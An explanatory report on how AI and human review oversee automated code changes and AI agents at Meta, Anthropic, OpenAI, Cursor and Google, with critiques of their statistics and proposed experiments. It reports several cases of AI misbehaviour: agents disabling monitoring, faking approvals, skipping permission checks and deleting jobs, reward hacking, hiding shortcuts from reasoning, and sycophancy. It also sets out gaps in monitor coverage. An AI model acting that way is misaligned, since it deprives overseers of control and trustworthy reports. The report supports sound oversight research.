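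Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts examined every incident and judged that human review would have detected none of them. This is reassuring, but they don't say how many incidents there were. If there were only five, the result would be compatible with reviewers catching up to 45% of such faults. The experts also knew that each change had caused an incident, and their judgment doesn't cover smaller bugs that engineers fixed without declaring an incident.

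People do seem to improve RACER's work. At the time of Adams and colleagues' study, 59% of RACER's changes merged without human revisions, so people may have revised or dropped as many as 41%. Many of those revisions may have been matters of taste, and RADAR might have sent the worst changes to a person anyway. Meta could check by running RADAR on the original versions and counting the real faults it would have let through.

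### Loosening the threshold from 25% to 50%

At one point, Meta let RADAR accept changes from the safest 50% instead of the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues report that the approval rate reached 60.31%. They conclude that the wider threshold increased automation without making the code less safe, but the evidence doesn't support either claim very well.

The paper doesn't give the approval rate before the change, so readers can't tell how much it rose. It acknowledges that Meta may have altered its models, its checks and the list of qualified sources at the same time. On safety, it repeats the ratios for all 535,290 changes instead of comparing reverts and incidents before and after, and it includes no statistical test.

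An average over all changes can hide a problem with the newly admitted ones. Suppose engineers revert 0.2% of the safest 25% of changes, 0.8% of the next 25%, and 1.5% of the changes RADAR doesn't handle. If RADAR merges equal numbers from the first two groups, its overall revert rate is 0.5%, one third of the rate for other changes. But engineers revert the changes admitted by the looser threshold four times as often as those RADAR already accepted.

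Meta should therefore report the revert rate for the second quarter separately, which it can do because every change has a score. It could also compare changes just on either side of the threshold. These are about equally risky, but RADAR can merge the ones on the safer side while people review the others, so any large difference in reverts would probably be due to the review.

An earlier claim about the risk score has a similar weakness. Mockus and colleagues report that during one winter holiday period, when Meta used the score to decide which changes to hold back, engineers merged 42% more changes than a year earlier, and outages fell by 52%. The score probably helped, since outages fell despite the extra changes. But Meta had no comparison group, so other improvements during the year could account for some of the fall.

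### A reduction of "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human review. That can't be literally true, because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human review takes 3.3 times as long, which would make the cut about 70%, or that it takes 330% longer, which would make it about 77%.

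The time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by only 35%. If the total fell by 70% or more, much of the difference probably came from something other than faster reviews. For example, simple changes may need fewer revisions, so they would close sooner no matter who reviewed them. The analysis compares how two groups changed over time, which works only if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. Adams and colleagues do not publish the trends or the full statistical model.

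### The experiment that would settle it

Meta could measure what human review adds by assigning it at random. After a change passed every RADAR check, software would either merge it or send it to an engineer who didn't know that RADAR had approved it. Because both groups would contain the same mixture of changes, how changes were chosen for review couldn't explain a difference in reverts or incidents.

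Meta already runs trials like this on its riskiest code. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly split 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% into two groups and assigned an extra reviewer to changes in one group. Authors in that group also saw a warning if they tried to merge without approval from a recommended reviewer. These authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more of the changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while the time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. The trial didn't measure whether incidents fell, and it can't show what review adds to low-risk changes. But it shows that Meta can randomise reviews without much disruption.

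The right size for the new trial depends on what Meta wants to detect. To detect a doubling in reverts, it would need 6,000 changes per group. Vercel would need many months to collect that many, but RADAR handles them in less than a day. At 15 minutes each, the human reviews would take 1,500 hours. Incidents are much rarer, so detecting a rise from one in 10,000 changes to two would require about 235,000 changes per group and almost 59,000 hours of human review.

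A cheaper design would count the serious faults that reviewers find before merging. Suppose engineers reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen changes that RADAR was ready to merge, which would take 750 hours, and found no serious fault. By the 3/n rule, such reviews would catch a serious fault in at most 0.1% of changes. That share is p × d in the cost rule, so Meta wouldn't need to estimate p and d separately. If a review costs $25, it would then be worthwhile only if a serious fault costs more than $25,000 on average, which might be true for code that runs a large advertising system but usually isn't for deletions of unused code.

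Randomising individual changes would miss the slower effects of review, such as what engineers learn about the code by reading their colleagues' changes. Adams and colleagues say that an analysis of who reviews whose code found the loss of shared knowledge acceptable so far, but they give no figures and warn that this may change as automation expands. To measure these effects, Meta would have to randomise whole teams, follow them for months, and check how well engineers can still repair code that only its author, or no one, has read.

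## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much of their agents' work people still check

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and also reviews it. When the same model writes and reviews code, it may miss the same errors both times. A similar problem arises with the agents that do research inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because other AI systems monitor them and people read very few of the records of their work.

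### How a code change reaches users

Reading every line by hand is close to impossible at the Claude Code team's current pace, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Changes instead go through a series of checks:

1. Before submission, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's conversation, reviews the edit.
2. After submission, automatic tests run on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
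3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the software ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person.
6. The tests run again on the latest version of the code with the change applied.
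7. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, behind a flag, which is a switch that can turn a feature off. Customers then receive it gradually.
8. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

Agents also do much of the repair work. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that when a reviewer finds a problem, an agent commonly updates the change before the change's author returns.

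The vote in step 3 removes false alarms, but it may also remove a real bug, and it can't add one that none of the agents found. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that few obvious false alarms get through. Engineers may ignore some false alarms without marking them.

Anthropic's customer version of this kind of review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. That is roughly the price of the 15-minute human review in the Vercel example, so it mainly saves engineers' attention rather than money.

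An AI author and an AI reviewer can also go back and forth indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a blog post by the developer paddo. This limit also reduces the risk of approving a bad change, since each extra round gives the reviewer another chance to approve it by mistake, as with the verifier in Cho and Sun's method.

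### Changes that always need a person

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the engineer who requested the change. Some changes will therefore reach users without anyone else having looked at them.

According to paddo, people must still approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests. These exceptions are sensible because a quick rollback might not undo the harm. A faulty updater could stop users from receiving the fix, and a bad edit to the test files could switch off checks that every later change relies on. Willison, a software developer who spoke with the team in July 2026, also reported that people reviewed critical changes, while the team increasingly relied on AI review for the product's "outer layers".

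An agent's approval never counts as a person's. At the startup Manji studied, by contrast, GitHub recorded an AI agent's approvals as the technical lead's. Keeping the two separate works only if the software can identify who is approving. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent hid malicious code in a bug fix for an open-source project and faked an approval from a second account, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

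A human approver may also know less about the code than before. According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. An engineer who approves a change to billing code needs to know what else depends on that code, and engineers used to learn this partly by reading other people's changes.

Anthropic recommends more human involvement to its customers than its own team requires. The version of its AI reviewer that it sells can't approve or block a change, and an Anthropic training course tells customers to require approval from a code owner, someone responsible for the files in question. The caution is reasonable, since the company can't test its classifier on every customer's code or make every customer release changes gradually. A customer who drops human approval because Anthropic did would be copying only one part of Anthropic's process.

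### Testing the reviewer on past incidents

According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case for the AI reviewer. If someone changes the reviewer's instructions, tools or model, the team discards the new version unless it scores higher. This is a stronger check than the revert rate, because the correct answers are known and the team can repeat the tests.

Such a test set has two likely weaknesses. It contains only faults that somebody noticed, so the reviewer may get better at catching familiar errors while missing others. If it contains no harmless changes, a reviewer could also raise its score by objecting to nearly everything. The team could prevent this by adding some and counting false alarms. Engineers' reactions to individual findings are another source of feedback, which a later section covers.

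### More changes, fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%.

Wang treats reverts and incidents as a guardrail. If either rate rises, the team has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it. The falling revert share is therefore a good sign, but the comparison can't show that fewer human approvals did no harm, because other things could have lowered the share:

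- Newer models may have written better code.
- Agents may have split the same work into more, smaller changes. If a task that used to take one change now takes two and only one of them fails, the reverted share halves.
- Engineers may have switched off more faulty features with flags instead of reverting the code.
- By mid-October, when the figures came out, engineers had had less time to discover faults in September's changes than in June's.

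The comparison also covers the whole process, so better tests before submission could have prevented enough errors to hide any harm from dropping a human approval. Assigning human reviews at random, as suggested for Meta, would separate the two effects.

### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

Adding reviewers helps much less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20 errors in 100. If three such reviewers made their mistakes independently, fewer than one error in 100 would get past all of them. But if the three are copies of one model that can't detect 10 of the 100 errors, at least 10 get through, and a fourth copy won't catch them.

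Some evidence suggests that Claude has such blind spots. In paddo's trials on past code changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. His work logs include 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the software counted twice.

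These figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also decided which findings were valid and rejected about a quarter. Most importantly, Claude did not do a second review for comparison, and a fresh run of the same model might have found some of the bugs too.

Having a different model check the work is still sensible where errors have serious consequences, but that check isn't fully independent. In 1Password's patching study, models from two companies did the grading and missed most copies of the flaw in the official Linux fix.

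Apollo Research applies the argument to deliberate misbehaviour. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research, including its review and major decisions, from people to agents. The researchers worry that an agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and that a monitor built from a similar model may overlook the signs or even collude with it. The agent could then tamper with the training or testing of the next model, which would do the same to the one after that.

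This argument depends on whether developers can recognise a misaligned model before they deploy it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A misaligned model could therefore go unnoticed, though this result doesn't show that one is in use now. Agents can also escape a monitor that isn't cooperating with them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had in some cases weakened the company's monitoring, including by starting new deployments with monitoring switched off.

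### From 50 million transcripts to 50

Anthropic's monitors look for harmful behaviour in transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did. Pistillo and colleagues combine figures from two of the company's reports to estimate how many of those records reach a person:

| Stage | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Produced on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by AI monitors | about 100,000 |
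| Read by people | about 50 |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. A second automatic stage filters out likely false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read, according to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in one to two million of all transcripts.

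That tiny fraction counts only what safety researchers read. Engineers also see much of what agents do while working with them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. But an engineer checking whether an agent finished a task may not notice that it also did something harmful.

For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that monitors escalated between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 internal coding sessions for review. The figure comes from a March 2026 report and is based on a different way of counting sessions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff read more than Anthropic's.

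Some activity never reaches a monitor. In the period the August report covers, Anthropic checked every output from its common agent software with a monitor that received only the output, according to ai.rud.is. A monitor that also received the preceding conversation checked 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other tool-use traffic. At the 0.2% rate, if the software picks requests at random, the monitor has an 18% chance of checking at least one of an agent's 100 requests. The cybersecurity incidents that contributed to Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in this other tool-use traffic.

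In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent a broad task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal agent use, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

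### Why the companies don't read everything

Reading 50 million transcripts a week, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200,000 full-time reviewers. Code has grown at a similar pace. Wang reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

The companies' better argument is that people find more misbehaviour when software chooses which transcripts they read. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts show serious misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 1,000 transcripts, including 80 of those 100. A random sample of 50 flagged transcripts would contain four serious cases on average, whereas only about one in 200 samples of that size from the full million would contain any.

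In March, Anthropic reported that 54% of its code changes received substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer. In one case, the reviewer caught a one-line edit that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would have missed it. These results show that an AI reviewer finds things people overlook, but not that it can replace human approval, which Anthropic still described at the time as "a human call".

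Anthropic could read far more than 50 transcripts without reading them all. Four or five people could read 1,000 flagged transcripts a week at ten minutes each. It would be most useful for them to read a random sample of the flags that the second stage discards, because no person would otherwise see a serious case among them. If researchers read 300 discarded flags and found nothing serious, the true share could still be up to 1%, or about 1,000 serious cases a week. Even this upper limit would be useful to know, since Anthropic says, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human-review stages.

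Reading random transcripts that no monitor flagged is much less productive. If one in a million contained sabotage, people would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

People can miss serious incidents when AI chooses what they review. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. In August, while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. It had happened in January and gone undetected for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, had complained in a letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had reported to him went undetected for about three months.

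### Decisions the labs keep for people

Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people at the leading labs still set research direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. They expect agents to take over some of these decisions soon, starting with which questions to study and which experiments to run.

They conclude that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. Their main evidence is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because by Anthropic's definition Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Anthropic also says that Claude isn't working fully autonomously in any part of the research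 the company measured.

Anthropic has said that it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" as agents do more of the research, but it has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a list that includes starting a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Weakening oversight belongs on the list for the same reason that people still approve changes to Claude Code's test files.

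Automation bias can affect even the decisions reserved for people, especially if an agent has prepared the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear.

### What Apollo wants the labs to disclose

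The companies now choose for themselves what to publish, and when. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to draw up a common standard. They propose that companies report:

- the share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that get past both the monitors and the people;
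- the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy;
- how autonomously agents work on each type of research task, and how much computing power they can use without approval;
- which decisions only people may make, and every case in which an agent made one anyway;
- the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject when making those decisions.

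The planted flaws would be the most informative, because they test every stage of review. A flaw counts as missed if no monitor detects it, if the filter discards it or if a person reads the transcript and doesn't notice it. US airport security already tests screeners by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the regulator knows. Apollo has tested both companies' automatic monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flags.

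To run such a test, Anthropic would need extra reviewers or a longer test period if people read only 50 transcripts a week, because 100 planted flaws that reached them would fill the queue for two weeks. The results would probably be too favourable, since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Response time matters because an agent can keep working until someone stops it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An average response time measured only to the start of review would leave out those two and a half hours.

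Pistillo and colleagues also warn that an incident with 5,000 flags could take years to clear at 50 a week. That rate does work out to almost two years, but the example is too pessimistic because a company would assign more people in an emergency, and reviewers could stop a group of agents after reading a few flags. Still, a sudden rise in response times would be a useful warning that reviewers can't keep up.

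Outsiders would have to check the numbers, and so far they have had limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. Evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

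Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims for such evaluators to test, including that monitors cover all internal use and would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Apollo, whose proposal this is, has an interest in the outcome because it has announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI, but the proposal would let any qualified evaluator do the work. The AI companies also have an interest in favourable results.

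More access won't remove the need to rely on AI. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), when METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents earlier in 2026, it had about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, and the investigators were still unsure whether those models were reporting accurately. Planted flaws avoid part of this problem, because the evaluator knows where they are and can count the ones that got through.

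## Training on what reviewers accept, reject and edit

Each time a person accepts, rejects or edits a correction, developers get evidence of how well the corrector works, which they can use to improve it. The Claude Code team tests its AI reviewer on past incidents, but incidents are rare. Reviewers make decisions all day, and collecting them takes almost no extra work. Developers can't assume these decisions give an accurate picture, though, because people approve some wrong corrections and never see most of what the software releases.

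### What one review yields

Suppose a supplier's invoice is for $1,205. A clerk types $1,250 into the ledger, the software proposes $1,520, and a reviewer rejects the proposal and enters $1,205. This review yields three pieces of data:

- a verdict: the correction was wrong;
- an edit: a better answer is $1,205;
- a preference: $1,205 is better than $1,520.

Reviewers' verdicts are enough to adjust the release threshold. The operator groups past corrections by score and looks for the score above which an acceptably small share were wrong. But if people review only the corrections that score below the threshold, the operator can tell from their verdicts whether it is safe to lower the threshold but not whether to raise it.

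Verdicts can also extend a test set. Vercel, for example, adds the risk labels that engineers have successfully disputed. Another use is to train a verifier to predict whether a person would accept a correction. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, seems to have used a simple verifier of this kind in 2022. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Copilot calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. The three are guessing that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

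Edits can change the corrector itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on them:

1. Imitation makes the model more likely to write the edited text in the same situation.
2. Preference training makes the edited text more likely relative to the rejected one.
3. Reinforcement learning treats the amount of editing as a penalty, and trains the model to write text that needs less of it.

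The preference method they tested, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to maximise the average of

log σ(β × [g(edited) − g(rejected)]).

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more likely a text has become since training began, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The value rises as the gap between the two texts' g values widens. The edited text can therefore be imperfect, as long as it is better than the rejected one.

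### Thorough and partial edits

This difference matters when reviewers fix only part of what is wrong. Misra and colleagues had a small language model write summaries and emails for a simulated user, which was a larger model given hidden preferences such as "brief". One version of the user edited each text to meet every preference, and another edited for only some of them at a time. After training on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, the small model wrote 200 new texts for the thorough user. The table shows how much that user still had to change, relative to text length, so lower is better.

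| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked well on summaries when the edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial. Preference training worked equally well on emails with thorough or partial edits, but on summaries with thorough edits it was worse than no training, possibly because the preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers only partly corrected this problem. Combining the two methods produced by far the best summaries but not the best emails.

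Misra and colleagues also trained several models and had software choose among them during use, based on how much editing each model's texts needed. This avoided the worst results but was never the best option. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which they found hard to implement.

Although the experiment dealt with style rather than facts and involved no real people, it suggests that a firm should find out how thoroughly its reviewers edit before training a model to imitate them. If a clerk fixes the amount on an invoice but overlooks a wrong date, a model trained to imitate the clerk learns to write the wrong date.

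The amount of editing is also a poor penalty for factual errors. Changing $1,520 to $1,205 takes a couple of keystrokes, while rewriting a clumsy but accurate sentence takes dozens. A model trained to minimise edits would learn to prioritise fixing clumsy sentences over wrong figures.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% rule

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on a simpler signal, whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor explained how it uses this signal for reinforcement learning.

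In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is above zero only when p is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises its reward will therefore make no suggestion when p is below 25%, without needing a separate filter like Copilot's. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

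The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions: if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 instead of 100, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

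Training lets the model vary its behaviour at random, then makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. This calculation is only valid for data from the current version, because an older version made different suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and collect their responses before the next training step. A cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The labels are only a rough record of what programmers think of the suggestions. Jackson and colleagues don't explain when Tab counts a suggestion as rejected, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the method that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds. Under that rule, a suggestion can be labeled as rejected because the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

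A 25% threshold suits a suggestion that takes a second to dismiss, but a correction that takes effect without anyone seeing it needs a much higher one. For the invoice firm, a right correction is worth $20 and a wrong one costs $500, so the rewards could be 20 and −500, with 0 for making no correction. If p is now the chance that the correction is right, the average reward is 20 × p − 500 × (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 96%. The firm would also have to know whether each correction was right, which it can't tell from a keystroke.

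### Rewards from longer tasks

By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can test and release a new version every five hours. In a comparison among users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays in the code is a better sign of quality than a keystroke, because the programmer has had time to notice a problem.

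Training on users' responses also led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid tool request. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The model also learned to ask the programmer questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Staff noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

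A corrector could exploit the same kind of gap. If cases passed to a person never count against it, it may learn to pass on everything difficult. That would be cautious but would take up much more of reviewers' time, and the error rate among its remaining corrections would fall even if it were no better at correcting.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people judge the results, but that holds only if the people notice them. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, partly by removing features from working programs and rewarding the model when its replacements passed the tests, and found that this could also cause unexpected reward hacking.

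What Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, learns is easier for people to inspect. Since April 2026, it has turned feedback into written rules for future reviews, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the feedback includes downvotes on Bugbot's comments, developers' replies, and problems that human reviewers raised and Bugbot missed. Bugbot tries out each candidate rule on new code changes, adopts it if supporting evidence accumulates, and drops it if developers keep objecting. Developers can also edit or delete a rule, which is much simpler than undoing a change to a model's weights.

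Zhao reports that developers now fix 78% of the bugs Bugbot reports before merging a change, up from 52% in July 2025, before Cursor introduced the rules. He treats the other 22% as false alarms, though some may be real bugs that developers were too rushed to fix. At Anthropic, a finding counts as incorrect only if an engineer marks it that way, and engineers did so for fewer than 1% of findings. The products differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Zhao counts a finding that gets no response as rejected, while Anthropic counts it as accepted.

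An AI judge decides whether the developer fixed each bug. When Cursor developed the measure, its staff checked the judge's answers with the people who had written the code and found nearly all of the answers correct. That check is worth copying, but it doesn't test the assumption that an unfixed bug was a false alarm.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

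OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with an answer, but people also tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once and called this an early assessment, nobody can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. A few days earlier, OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

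OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it fully, and they seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to favour the same fault, just as Vectara's corrector scored well with Vectara's own detector. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy specifically, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test results are good.

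Authors are likely to accept a fix to a typing error and to resist one that contradicts something they believe. A corrector trained on their approval could therefore learn to leave their mistaken beliefs uncorrected, and its acceptance rate would rise as it did.

### Superficial approvals as false labels

Reviewers who have no stake in the answer also produce false labels. Suppose the invoice firm's clerks review 1,000 corrections, of which 50 are wrong. They catch 60% of the wrong ones and reject one in twenty of the good ones, as before. The training data then look like this:

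| | Labelled wrong | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong corrections | 30 | 20 |
| 950 right corrections | about 48 | about 902 |

Only 30 of the 78 corrections the clerks rejected are wrong, so a model trained to avoid whatever they rejected would mostly learn to avoid good corrections. Only about 2% of the corrections they approved are wrong, but these make up 40% of all the wrong corrections.

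A large amount of data can partly make up for random mistakes by the clerks, but people tend to miss the same kinds of error, especially when automation bias makes a plausible suggestion easy to accept. Suppose the 30 errors that the clerks caught were obvious, such as a missing digit, and the 20 they missed were subtle, such as a payment in the wrong currency. Training on their verdicts could eliminate the obvious errors and leave every subtle one. The true error rate would fall from 5% to 2%, but the clerks' catch rate would fall from 60% to zero. They would find no errors in the next 1,000 corrections, and the firm might conclude from the 3/n rule that the error rate was below 0.3%.

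### Google's penalty for shortcuts

Training can also teach a model to hide what its reviewers object to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

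If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned about 89 of them. If the total then rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would show a 10% drop, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and the number it didn't mention had quadrupled.

This was one small run, unconnected to any production model, and the 26% figure is based on features that tend to accompany shortcuts, not on confirmed cases. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably did cause the model to stop mentioning them. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

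Training on reviewers' verdicts could also teach a corrector to leave doubts out of its explanations. This will happen if reviewers approve a correction when the explanation sounds sure but reject the same correction when the explanation includes a doubt. To prevent this, a firm could take its training labels from people who see the correction and the source but not the explanation. The usual reviewers could still read the explanation, because their verdicts would no longer be used for training.

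### Selective labels

Even correct verdicts can mislead if they cover an unrepresentative set of cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail decisions, an example from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until the trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, so software trained on past defendants can learn only from those whom judges released. D'Amour (2025) makes the more general point, in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, that the data come from the same decision system that the developers want to improve.

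When a system automates corrections, only the ones people review get labels. Suppose a system makes 10,000 corrections, sends the 1,000 most doubtful to reviewers and releases the other 9,000. The operator then audits 180 of the released corrections, chosen at random.

| | Corrections | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
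| Released | 9,000 | 180 | 9 | 450 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,180 | 159 | 600 |

The reviewed cases alone give an error rate of 15%. Adding the audited cases without adjustment gives 159 ÷ 1,180, or 13.5%, which is still far too high because doubtful cases dominate the data. Weighting each case by the number of cases it represents corrects this. Each reviewed correction counts once, and each audited one counts 50 times (9,000 ÷ 180). The nine errors in the audit therefore count as 450, and adding the 150 found in review gives an overall rate of 600 ÷ 10,000, or 6%.

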